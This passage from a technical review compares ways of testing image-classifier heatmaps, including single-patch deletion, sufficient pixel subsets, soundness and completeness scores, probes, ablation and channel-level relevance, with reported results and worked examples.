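| RISE, noise baseline | 0.065 | 0.119 | 0.412 |
| Input × gradient with SmoothGrad, absolute | 0.065 | 0.155 | 0.274 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.224 |
| Input × gradient with SmoothGrad | −0.005 | −0.006 | 0.188 |

(The remaining two methods, attention rollout and a form of relevance propagation, work only on transformers. On the vision transformer, relevance propagation shared first place with integrated gradients.)

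The scores on the ResNet-50 are low. A rank correlation of 0.25 means that very roughly 58% of pairs of patches are in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. So even the best of these heatmaps is a poor guide to which of two patches matters more when deleted.

The signs of the pixel scores matter. Dropping them halved the test score of integrated gradients with a noise baseline, which supports the suspicion that absolute values hid some of the differences between the cat and dog networks in the watermark study. The cumulative test gives the opposite result. SmoothGrad-Squared, one of the best methods in ROAR, ranks near the bottom here.

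Fine-tuning also changed which method ranked first. Grad-CAM was clearly ahead on the original network but fell behind integrated gradients on the fine-tuned one, although the overall rankings remained similar (a correlation of 0.89). Changing the baseline to noise or blur for both fine-tuning and testing gave nearly the same ranking of methods (correlations of 0.99 and 0.96), as did repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds.

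### What the single-patch test leaves out

IDSDS compares each heatmap with the results of occlusion. An occlusion map made with the same 16 patches and baseline would score exactly 1 for any network. The test therefore measures how well a quickly computed heatmap approximates the results of one particular intervention, and the score can't be a better guide to importance than that intervention is.

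Hesse and colleagues describe several limitations. The test can't judge which pixels within a patch matter. With 64 smaller patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to be of much use. The test also uses a fine-tuned network instead of the original one that people wanted to explain. To check how much fine-tuning had changed the network, Hesse and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to the correct class. These differed by 0.049 on average for the ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. Individual feature maps also responded to much the same images as before. These results suggest that the original and fine-tuned networks use similar evidence. But training with missing patches might teach a network to rely less on any single patch, and that reliance is what the test measures.

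The test's most serious limitation is that it deletes patches only one at a time. This assumes that each patch has its own separate effect, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption is nearly true of a BagNet, which helps to explain its score of 0.797, but it fails for functions like OR, where either of two inputs is enough.

Suppose an image has four patches, a, b, c and d. The classifier's logit is 6 if a or b or both are present, plus 1 if c is present. Patch d has no effect. The intact image has a logit of 7.

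| | a | b | c | d | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when deleted alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Heatmap that marks only c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Patches a and b together supply six sevenths of the logit, but deleting either one alone changes nothing. The single-patch test gives a perfect score to a heatmap that gives them no importance, and a negative score to the heatmap that divides the logit correctly. Cumulative deletion scores this case correctly. Deleting the patches in the order a, b, c, d takes the logit through 7, 7, 1, 0, 0, for an AOPC of 4. Moving c to the front gives 7, 6, 6, 0, 0 and an AOPC of 3.2.

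An experimenter has to remove several patches at once to find evidence that appears in several places, but the more patches are missing, the less the image looks like the ones the network was trained on. Fine-tuning on every combination of missing patches would make all of them familiar to the network, but it would also change the network more.

### How the settings decide the winner

Recent medical studies show that much still depends on the details of the test. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a transformer-based classifier to sort breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. They ran deletion tests on 116 samples with four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced its pixels with black, white or the lowest brightness in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the transformer's computation. The table gives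 the average confidence over the whole deletion curve, so lower is better. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over positions.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
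| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no heatmap was much better than random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all four heatmaps were clearly better than random. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so a few black patches probably disrupted the classifier's output wherever they were. Someone who ran only the black-patch test could have concluded that heatmaps contain no information about what this network uses.

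Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods changes with the type of replacement. The evidence for this is weaker, because gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM swap places at the top by margins well within the statistical uncertainty. They prefer attention masking, partly because it separates the methods more clearly, though that doesn't prove it is more accurate. Attention masking does have the advantage of leaving a patch out without adding anything to the image. The study covers one classifier, which was right only 57% of the time.

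Deletion and insertion scores can also rank the same heatmap methods differently. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) introduced a method related to Grad-CAM that combines a coarse layer with a finer one, and compared it with nine alternatives, including their own single-layer version. On brain scans with tumours, the new method had the best insertion score of the ten but the seventh-best deletion score. On everyday photographs, it came second on both.

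Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that deletion guided by a finely detailed map removes scattered pixels, which harms the image less than removing a solid blob. They also suggest that deletion is less trustworthy on medical scans because the altered images are so unlike the training data. Their explanation is convenient for them because they developed the method, but it fits Song and colleagues' finding that removing rectangles did much more damage than removing scattered pixels. The single-layer version, which produces coarser maps, also did better on deletion for the brain scans and slightly worse on insertion.

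## Keeping only the important pixels

Researchers can search directly for a small set of pixels that preserves the classifier's decision when a baseline replaces all the others, instead of testing a heatmap's ranking of the pixels. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) call this set a sufficient input subset and use such sets to argue that image classifiers rely on patterns that mean nothing to people.

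A set of pixels S is a sufficient input subset for class c if

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

and no smaller part of S meets the same condition. Here f_c is the probability the network gives to the class, x_S is the image with everything outside S masked, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99.

### Backward selection

Checking every set of pixels would take far too long, so Carter and colleagues look for a small one by backward selection:

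1. Start with the whole image and note which class the network predicts.
2. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, and record the probability of that class each time.
3. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal does the least harm.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the whole image is blank.
5. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the probability reaches the threshold.

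The four-patch classifier from the previous section has a logit of 6 if patch a or b is present, plus 1 if c is present, and d has no effect. Suppose the threshold is a logit of 6.

| Patches left | Logit without a | Without b | Without c | Without d | Patch masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | a |
| b, c, d | – | 1 | 6 | 7 | d |
| b, c | – | 1 | 6 | – | c |
| b | – | 0 | – | – | b |

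Restoring b alone brings the logit back to 6, so the procedure returns b. But a, b and d were tied in the first round, and the procedure removed a first only because it was first in the list. If it had removed b first, it would have returned a.

The way ties are broken matters in practice too. For one of Carter and colleagues' networks, the selected pixels gathered along the bottom edge of the images. When the researchers broke ties at random instead, the selected pixels moved towards the centre.

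An image of 32 by 32 pixels takes about 525,000 runs of the network, which is feasible for small networks. An ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would take about 4 billion. For these photographs, Carter and colleagues use the gradient to estimate in one step the effect of masking each remaining pixel, and then mask 100 pixels per round. The resulting sets pass the threshold but may be larger than necessary.

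### Confident on about 25 pixels

Carter and colleagues ran the full search on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ship, cat and frog. They used three types of network and looked at the test images that each one classified with at least 99% confidence. On average, between 2.2% and 2.5% of an image's pixels, or about 25 pixels, were enough to keep the confidence that high.

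They then kept 5% of the pixels in every image, either the last ones left by backward selection or a random 5%. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly. Guessing would give 10%. The last two columns are for new networks of the same type, which they trained and tested only on these reduced images.

| Network | Whole images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network, selected 5% | New network, random 5% |
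|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The original networks did almost as well on the selected pixels as on whole images, and were slightly more confident. But other networks trained on whole images did poorly on those pixels. On the pixels selected for one ResNet18, a second ResNet18 with different starting weights was right only 25.8% of the time, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%.

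On ImageNet, the results were similar for Inception v3, which classified 77.2% of whole photographs correctly and 73.9% when it had only a selected tenth of the pixels. They were weaker for ResNet50, whose accuracy fell from 76.1% to 45.1%. The pixel sets that kept Inception v3 at least 90% confident covered 9.1% of the image on average and were concentrated near the borders. The set for a pizza followed the edge of the plate and the table, the set for a giant panda included bamboo, and the set for a traffic light consisted of sky.

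Carter and colleagues also asked four volunteers to classify 100 of the CIFAR-10 images. The volunteers were right 19.2% of the time on average with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with 50%. People get roughly 94% right when they see the whole image.

### The argument for overinterpretation

Carter and colleagues conclude that the networks suffer from overinterpretation, which means finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. This is harder to detect than ordinary overfitting because the patterns may also hold in the test images, so accuracy stays high. One of their examples is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the rulers dermatologists placed in the picture when they already suspected cancer.

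Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A network is confident when only the selected pixels are visible.
2. People can't tell what those pixels show.
3. New networks can learn the classes from such pixels, so the patterns are really in the data and aren't a quirk of one network.
4. The network therefore relies on meaningless patterns when it classifies whole photographs.

The confidence was measured on images that are 95% blank. Carter and colleagues stress that the remaining pixels are unmodified, unlike in adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. But blanking the other pixels still changes the image as a whole. Backward selection also tries half a million versions of each image and keeps the highest-scoring one in every round, so it may well exploit errors that never occur on ordinary photographs.

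The poor results on other networks fit this suspicion. If 50 pixels showed something typical of ships, we would expect a second network trained the same way to respond to them. Carter and colleagues suggest instead that the data contain many different patterns and that each network learns different ones. As evidence, they report that networks trained with a random 20% of pixels blanked out needed larger sufficient sets, and they think this training disrupts the meaningless patterns. But this doesn't settle the matter, because networks trained with missing pixels may just make fewer strange errors on masked images.

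The comparison with people is less striking than it looks, because backward selection chose the pixels to suit a particular network. Other networks scored between 26% and 29% on such pixels, not far above the volunteers' 19%. (The comparison is rough. The volunteers saw only images that the networks had classified correctly, with pixels selected for earlier versions of the networks.)

### What the retrained networks learned

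The retraining result is the main support for the claim that the patterns are really in the data. But mask leakage could also explain the result, because a new network could learn the class from the positions of the selected pixels, even if those pixels showed only sky.

As a precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the class the network had predicted rather than the true class, so the true label was not used in the selection. But the prediction is right about 95% of the time, and a new network that could infer the prediction from the selected pixels would be right just as often.

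Their own results are some evidence that this happened. A ResNet20 trained on pixels selected for a ResNet18 was 94.9% accurate, higher than its usual 92.5% on whole images. A ResNet18 trained on pixels selected for a ResNet20 was 92.5% accurate, lower than its usual 95.2%. In both cases the new network was about as accurate as the network that had guided the selection. One way to check would be to paint all the selected pixels white and train a network on their positions alone.

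Random pixels can't leak the answer, so they give a better idea of how much information a few pixels contain. On CIFAR-10, a random 5% was enough for about 50% accuracy. On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 trained on a random 10% got 64.5%, against 71.4% for the selected 10%. With five guesses, the random pixels did slightly better (85.4% against 83.7%), as one might expect if selection favours a single answer. The accuracy with random pixels is not very surprising, because a tenth of an ImageNet photograph is about 8,900 pixels, as many as in a complete 95 by 95 picture, and they are spread over the whole scene.

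### Sufficient pixels that the network may not use

Even a genuine pattern may be only one of many in the image that would be enough for the network to classify it. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues' faster search selected pixels mostly near the edges, unlike their full search. They argue, correctly, that both kinds of set are valid because every set passes the test. But the positions of the pixels depend on the search as well as on the network. Only the faster search was practical on ImageNet, so the pixels near the borders are weak evidence that Inception v3 relies on backgrounds.

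Pixels can also be enough for a label on an otherwise blank image yet have no effect in the full photograph. Suppose a classifier's logit is the larger of two scores, one for the object and one for the background, and it gives the label whenever the logit is above 2. In one photograph, the object's score is 10 and the background's is 3. The background alone is enough for the label, because 3 is above 2. But removing it from the full photograph changes nothing, because the logit is still 10.

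Carter and colleagues have shown convincingly that a network can be very confident about images that look like noise to a person, so a sufficient set of pixels may not be recognisable. But to show that Inception v3 uses the plate to recognise the pizza, they would have to change the plate in the full photograph and see whether the score for "pizza" falls.

### Masks for the wrong label

A search that can find pixels supporting the right label may also find pixels supporting a wrong one. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022). For a photograph of a bird, one network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. The researchers then searched for a mask that would support "frog". As they restored the photograph's pixels in the order given by this mask, the probability of "frog" averaged about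 0.71. For a photograph of a ship, a mask for "cat" raised the average probability of "cat" to about 0.18.

A test that asks only whether the kept pixels preserve the label would have accepted the frog mask as an explanation of "frog". Gupta and colleagues therefore borrow two requirements from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove false ones. Let f be the network's probability for a label on the whole image, and let g be the average probability along the insertion curve, starting from a grey image. Then

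completeness = g/f and soundness = f/g

with each capped at 1. (This completeness has nothing to do with the completeness of integrated gradients, which concerns the sum of the scores.) If the numerator is very small, a floor of 0.01 for completeness or 0.001 for soundness takes its place, so that labels with negligible probabilities don't dominate the result. Gupta and colleagues compute both scores for every label, take the worst label for each image, and average over the images.

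In one ImageNet photograph, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. One version of the method produced a mask for "desktop computer" with an average probability of 0.29. This was more than twice the original 0.13, so the soundness was only about 0.45. With a stronger penalty on ragged masks, the average fell to 0.15 and the soundness rose to almost 0.9, while completeness hardly changed.

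The first mask may not have been worse. Softmax probabilities sum to one, so hiding the desk should lower the probability of "desk" and raise that of "desktop computer." A mask that correctly picked out the computer could therefore lose points for soundness. The frog mask is a clearer failure because the picture contained no frog.

Gupta and colleagues then compared several methods on 1,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Their own method adjusts a mask until the classifier gives the kept pixels the same label when they are pasted onto other randomly chosen photographs. Higher scores are better in every column except deletion.

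| Source of the map | Insertion | Deletion | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues' method | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Same, weaker penalty on ragged masks | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Same, grey instead of other photographs | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang and colleagues' masks | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Input × gradient | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
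| Random scores | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Blob in the centre of the image | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The last row shows that insertion scores can mislead, because a blob in the centre of every image did as well on insertion as Gupta and colleagues' default method. The blob contains no information about the network or the photograph, and presumably did well because most ImageNet objects are near the centre. The new scores do distinguish the blob from the default method. On these scores, smoothing lowered completeness a little but raised soundness a lot, which is a reason to prefer smooth masks regardless of how they look to people.

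However, a method can easily score well on soundness. Phang and colleagues' program draws one mask for the top label, and the evaluation reused it for every other label. A method that never tries to support a wrong label will rarely do so. When Gupta and colleagues reused their own masks in the same way, their soundness rose sharply and their completeness didn't fall. They recommend treating the two scores as a sanity check, not as proof that a method is safe to rely on.

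### Searching with rectangles

ReX, a program by Chockler and colleagues, looks for sufficient sets without using gradients or any other internal information. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Mask every combination of the four, run the network on each version, and note which versions keep the original label.
3. Give each rectangle a degree of responsibility based on these results.
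4. Divide the rectangles that matter into four again and repeat. If the label needs two rectangles together, keep one intact while dividing the other.
5. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility.
6. Start again from a new random division, 20 times by default, and average the results into a heatmap.
7. Starting from a blank image, add pixels in order of responsibility until the network gives the original label.

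Chockler and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a bus that has a person standing in front of it. After one round, the heatmap was crude. After ten, it had a peak on each side of the person, and after 100, the strongest peak was around the rear tyre. The rear tyre was enough to get the label "bus", while the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

ReX's standard for "sufficient" is looser than Carter and colleagues'. It requires the original label to rank first but sets no minimum probability. With 1,000 classes, the top label can have a low probability, so "sufficient" may mean only that no other label scored higher.

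Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other methods by applying the last step to each method's heatmap. The table gives the average share of an ImageNet photograph needed to recover the label.

| Source of the ranking | ResNet50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
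| Gradient SHAP | 28.6% | 38.7% | 13.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |

(ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with some design features borrowed from transformers.)

ReX unsurprisingly came first, since it is the only method in the table designed to find small sets of pixels under this kind of masking. With integrated gradients, ResNet50 recovered its label only after about 40% of a photograph was revealed, in order of importance, so the brightest pixels in such a heatmap are far from sufficient. This may be partly because integrated gradients marks scattered pixels, which a network trained on ordinary photographs handles badly.

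ReX did worse on deletion than several of the methods it beat on size. Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion is a poor test when an image contains several sufficient sets, such as a photograph of a starfish with four separate ones. If a heatmap marks all four, the classifier keeps the label until all of them have been deleted, so the deletion curve stays high. Their argument seems right, and the same redundancy undermines tests of single patches. The redundancy also means that any one set ReX returns leaves out other pixels that would have worked equally well.

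The pixel sets ReX finds look more sensible than those of Carter and colleagues. On photographs with the objects outlined, 64% of ReX's pixels for ResNet50 lay inside the relevant object. The search methods probably explain much of the difference. ReX starts from large rectangles, which favours compact regions, while Carter and colleagues' faster search can leave pixels anywhere.

### How much of a photograph different networks need

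Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to compare 15 networks, three of each of five types, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the range of average set sizes for each type, and the networks' accuracy on the 500 photographs with known labels.

| Type of network | Share of the image needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 23–25% | 80–84% |
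| ResNet152 | 13–14% | 83–84% |
| Vision transformer | 10–16% | 87–90% |
| ConvNeXt | 5–8% | 88–89% |
| EVA (a very large vision transformer) | 5–7% | 89% |

The sets were also in different places. Kelly and colleagues took the best network of each type and measured the overlap between their sets, on a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets). For each pair of networks, the average overlap was between 0.14 and 0.30, even on photographs that all five networks classified correctly.

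Kelly and colleagues describe the networks with small sets as "myopic" and suggest that they may be overfitted. But these networks were also among the most accurate, and recognising a peacock from a small part of it could equally be a strength. Kelly and colleagues also note that the size of the set seems to reflect how well a network handles masked images. If so, the table is weaker evidence of how much of an ordinary photograph each network uses.

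The numbers also depend on the procedure. Carter and colleagues needed 9% of the image to keep Inception v3 at least 90% confident, while Kelly and colleagues needed 24% just to keep its label. However, Carter and colleagues included only photographs that the network had classified confidently. Both teams hoped that the size of the set might reveal mistakes, but their results conflict. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones in Carter and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, but larger sets, by 2.6 percentage points, in Kelly and colleagues' experiments.

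### Soft masks

The low overlap between networks might come from the randomness of the search. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with a method called SEAMS, which gives every pixel a value between 0 (replace) and 1 (keep) and adjusts all the values together by gradient descent. The aim is to keep as little of the image as possible while matching the network's output on the original.

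The replacement is a mixture of a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and a distractor, which is the same photograph strongly rotated, warped and recoloured. The search uses new distractors at every step, which makes the mask less likely to depend on one particular background. SEAMS can also preserve the network's internal summary of the image instead of the class probability, which produces a different mask.

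Running SEAMS five times on the same network gave similar masks, with a correlation of about 0.84. Masks for a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt had a correlation of only 0.27. So for this method at least, most of the difference comes from the networks, not from chance in the search.

Trędowicz and colleagues also kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest using the method from ROAD. With SEAMS, the average probability of the original class was 74% for one vision transformer and 76% for another. The best of the other methods reached 56% and 59%, integrated gradients about 50%, and SmoothGrad only 14%. Searching for sufficient pixels evidently works better than choosing them from gradient-based heatmaps.

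In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to keep one or a few strawberries and leave out the rest. Trędowicz and colleagues say the method should do this, since one strawberry is enough. But a reader who took the mask for an ordinary heatmap would wrongly conclude that the other strawberries had no effect. They also caution that the kept pixels are sufficient only in combination with whatever replaces the other pixels. A blurred photograph still shows the scene's colours and layout, which may provide some of the evidence for the label.

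### Images with billions of pixels

Searches like these take a lot of computation when the image is large. A microscope image of tissue can have more than a billion pixels, and a tumour may occupy a tiny part of it. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) presents WaFR, a method that reduces the computation by dividing the image step by step, much as ReX does. But WaFR ranks regions by removing them, so it tests something closer to necessity than to sufficiency.

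WaFR starts with a grid of 4 by 4 squares, replaces each square in turn with a very coarse version, and records how far the classifier's score falls. It then divides a square into four only if the fall is more than a quarter of the largest fall at that level. It uses a further 127 runs with random masks to rank the areas it didn't divide.

On whole slides, WaFR needed a median of 176 runs of the classifier. On one slide for which Danese and colleagues give timings, it needed 458 runs, while an earlier method that also divides the image step by step needed 27,968. WaFR's maps also matched the tumour outlines drawn by experts better than those of any other method that works by altering the image. Grad-CAM's maps matched the outlines even better, but Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals.

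The savings depend on the assumption that a region can be skipped if removing it makes little difference. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when the evidence is redundant. If a slide has two tumours and either is enough for the diagnosis, the search may pass over both. A search for a sufficient set would find one of the tumours but could leave the other unmarked.

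## Measuring what highlighted pixels do inside the network

Deletion tests and searches for sufficient pixels measure how pixels affect the output, but not what the network computes in between. If covering the wheel of a car lowers the score for "car", the network may have recognised a wheel, or it may have responded to a dark curve or a patch of shiny metal. To tell these apart, researchers have to find out whether the network's activations represent something like a wheel, and whether the output depends on that representation.

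### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on one layer's activations to test whether they can read a property from them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers, because they take a measurement without affecting the network. For a layer with activations h, the probe computes

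p = softmax(Wh + b)

Training the probe adjusts only W and b, while the network's weights stay fixed. To look for wheels, for example, a researcher would run the network on photographs with and without wheels, record h each time, train the probe to tell the two groups apart, and test it on new photographs. The weights of this yes-or-no probe define a direction in the layer's activation space, and the probe's output depends on how far the activations extend along that direction.

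Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the ImageNet class at different depths of a ResNet-50. The probes' error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. The error falls because the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to read. Later layers can't contain more information about the photograph than earlier ones, since each layer is computed from the one before it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as rows of code. The code contains all the information in the photograph, but a person couldn't quickly recognize the lion from it.

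A probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. In a handwritten-digit network whose weights were still random, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. The random layers happened to make the digits easier to tell apart, though the network couldn't yet classify them.

### Readable but unused

A trained network can also contain information that it never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with three inputs, i, j and k, and three hidden units. The first unit computes i + j, the second i + j + k, and the third k. The output copies the second unit. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the first unit is 5 and the output is 9. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit to 0 or 100 leaves the output at 9.

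Ablation tests for this directly. It removes a unit or direction inside the network, usually by setting it to zero, to see what depends on it. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probing with ablation in four networks trained on ImageNet. They used 50 classes for AlexNet, and eight for VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class and layer, they followed these steps:

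1. Measure each unit's selectivity, which is the difference between its average activation for the class and for other classes.
2. Measure each unit's magnitude, which is its average activation over all the images.
3. Divide the units into four equal groups by selectivity, and each of those into four by magnitude, to get 16 groups of the same size.
4. Train a probe on each group to recognise the class.
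5. Set a whole group to zero and count how many places the correct class falls in the network's ranking of all the classes.

The most accurate probes came from groups of units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other classes. Setting most of these groups to zero did little damage. The main exception was the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active. Removing it from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, but "junco" fell by no more than 60 places in any layer. Removing this group also did the most damage in the other three networks, though some other groups mattered too in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101.

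Accurate decoding therefore predicted damage only where the units were also highly active. Hayne and colleagues think probes are somewhat useful for interpreting networks because the units they identify overlap with the ones that matter.

Part of the result may come from ablating units by setting them to zero, which changes little if their activations were already close to zero. Units that respond less to bookcases than to other things presumably have low activations when the picture shows a bookcase. A probe can use those low activations as evidence of a bookcase, but ablation barely changes them. Raising these units to their usual level would better test whether the network depends on their low activations.

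### From pixels to channels

Several methods connect heatmaps to probes and ablation by finding the feature maps, or channels, that important pixels feed. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017), an early example, selected the filters most relevant to each class, made heatmaps of the pixels associated with them, and checked the selection by comparing the effect of removing those filters with that of removing random ones.

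Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, search for a small set of channels that is enough for the decision, much as others search for sufficient pixels. Their mask multiplies each channel's activations in a layer by a single value between 0 and 1, which is the same everywhere in the image. For a fixed number of channels, they look for the mask that gives the highest class score. They then take the smallest number of channels for which that score is at least as high as the original score.

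Fong and colleagues used a layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, that has 528 channels. In one of their examples, keeping 25 of them was enough. Adding up the activations of the kept channels gives a heatmap of where they respond. To see what they respond to, Fong and colleagues generated an image that strongly excites the same channels.

The experiment switches off the other 503 channels, so its result is causal evidence that the 25 are sufficient. But another set of channels might work equally well, just as another set of pixels might. Setting most activations to zero may also give the later layers inputs unlike those they received in training, as covering a photograph with black squares does for the first layer.

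*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) introduces concept relevance propagation, which builds on layer-wise relevance propagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation merges the relevance from all channels into one heatmap. The new method keeps only the relevance of a chosen channel and passes it down to the pixels, which gives a heatmap for that channel. The values in that heatmap add up to the channel's contribution to the score.

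To find out what a channel represents, Achtibat and colleagues collect the pictures in which it had the most relevance for a class, rather than those that activated it most. People then look at these pictures and name the channel. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mostly marked the head. The heatmaps for individual channels showed channels for red spots and black eyes on the head and two channels for dots on the body, and the dotted texture contributed most to the decision.

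Channels that respond to the same pixels can also have opposite effects. Four channels in a VGG-16 network responded to buttons. When the picture showed a remote control, two channels for round buttons counted towards that label, and one for keyboard keys counted against it. For a laptop, these effects were nearly reversed. A single heatmap that marks the buttons can't show which channels count for or against a label.

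In another example, the heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a band containing a watermark. The most relevant channels there seemed to respond to thin white strokes, as in writing. Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another and recorded the network's confidence. These channels helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive, so it must also have used other evidence.

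They then looked for other classes in which one of these channels was relevant, and found similar watermarks in the photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. But the channel was also relevant to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it would probably do harm as well as good.

The watermark study connects highlighted pixels to channels, and those channels to the output. The evidence for the second connection is stronger because it comes from an intervention, setting the channels to zero. The connection between the watermark and the channels depends on the rule for dividing relevance.

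### Head, body and background

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, work in the opposite direction. They choose a region of the image and calculate which channels carry its relevance. Their calculation multiplies each channel's relevance by the share of it that comes from the region. They illustrate it with a small network whose output is 6:

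| Route to the output | From input 1 | From input 2 | From a bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through hidden unit 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Through hidden unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Directly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

An ordinary heatmap shows only the totals in the bottom row. Concept relevance propagation gives the row for one hidden unit, and the new method gives the column for one part of the input. The column for input 2 shows that two of its three points pass through unit 1.

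Gibaru and Nyiri applied this to VGG-16, using 200 photographs of cats and dogs in which people had marked the animal and its head. The table gives medians for a rule that follows only positive contributions.

| Part of the picture | Share of the area | Share of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 21% | 42% |
| Body | 26% | 22% |
| Background | 49% | 18% |
| Biases | – | 17% |

Relative to its size, the head received about 2.5 times as much relevance as the body, and it received more than the body in 198 of the 200 photographs. Half of the head's relevance passed through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. The top ten channels for the head got 76% of their relevance from it, and only three were also among the body's top ten. The head and body therefore seem to reach the output largely through different channels.

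Gibaru and Nyiri say that this accounting is not a causal test. On another 50 photographs, the same rule ranked the pixels almost identically for the network's top two classes. Figures such as the head's 42% may therefore mostly reflect which parts of an animal activate the network, and explain less about why it labelled the animal as one breed rather than another.

One could test the 24 channels by setting them to zero and comparing the damage with that from zeroing 24 random channels. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) made this kind of comparison in a convolutional network. Multiplying the activations of eight filters associated with a target class by 30 to 70 changed the prediction to that class in 76.3% of trials, against 6.7% for eight random filters. Such large activations would probably never occur naturally, but removing the chosen filters also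 disrupted the network's behaviour more than removing random ones, by 34.7 percentage points. These effects came from groups of filters, not single units.

### Whether a unit keeps its meaning

People usually name a channel or unit after looking at a few pictures, and the name may not fit others. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues tested this in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* with RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in which people outlined 18 attributes, such as wheels, horns and floppy ears.

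They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples and examined the units in the layer just below the logits. For each unit, they took the ten photographs that activated it most from a class's training set. They made a Grad-CAM map for the unit instead of for a logit, kept the parts at least half as strong as the peak, and compared them with the outline of each attribute. They scored the overlap by intersection over union, the area the two shapes share divided by the total area they cover together. For each attribute, they selected the unit with the best match and tested it on new photographs.

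The best unit for floppy ears on dogs averaged a score of about 0.5 on the new photographs. If the two shapes were the same size, they would share two thirds of their area. Moayeri and colleagues say that units generalise in this way for some pairs of class and attribute, but they discuss only floppy ears on dogs in detail.

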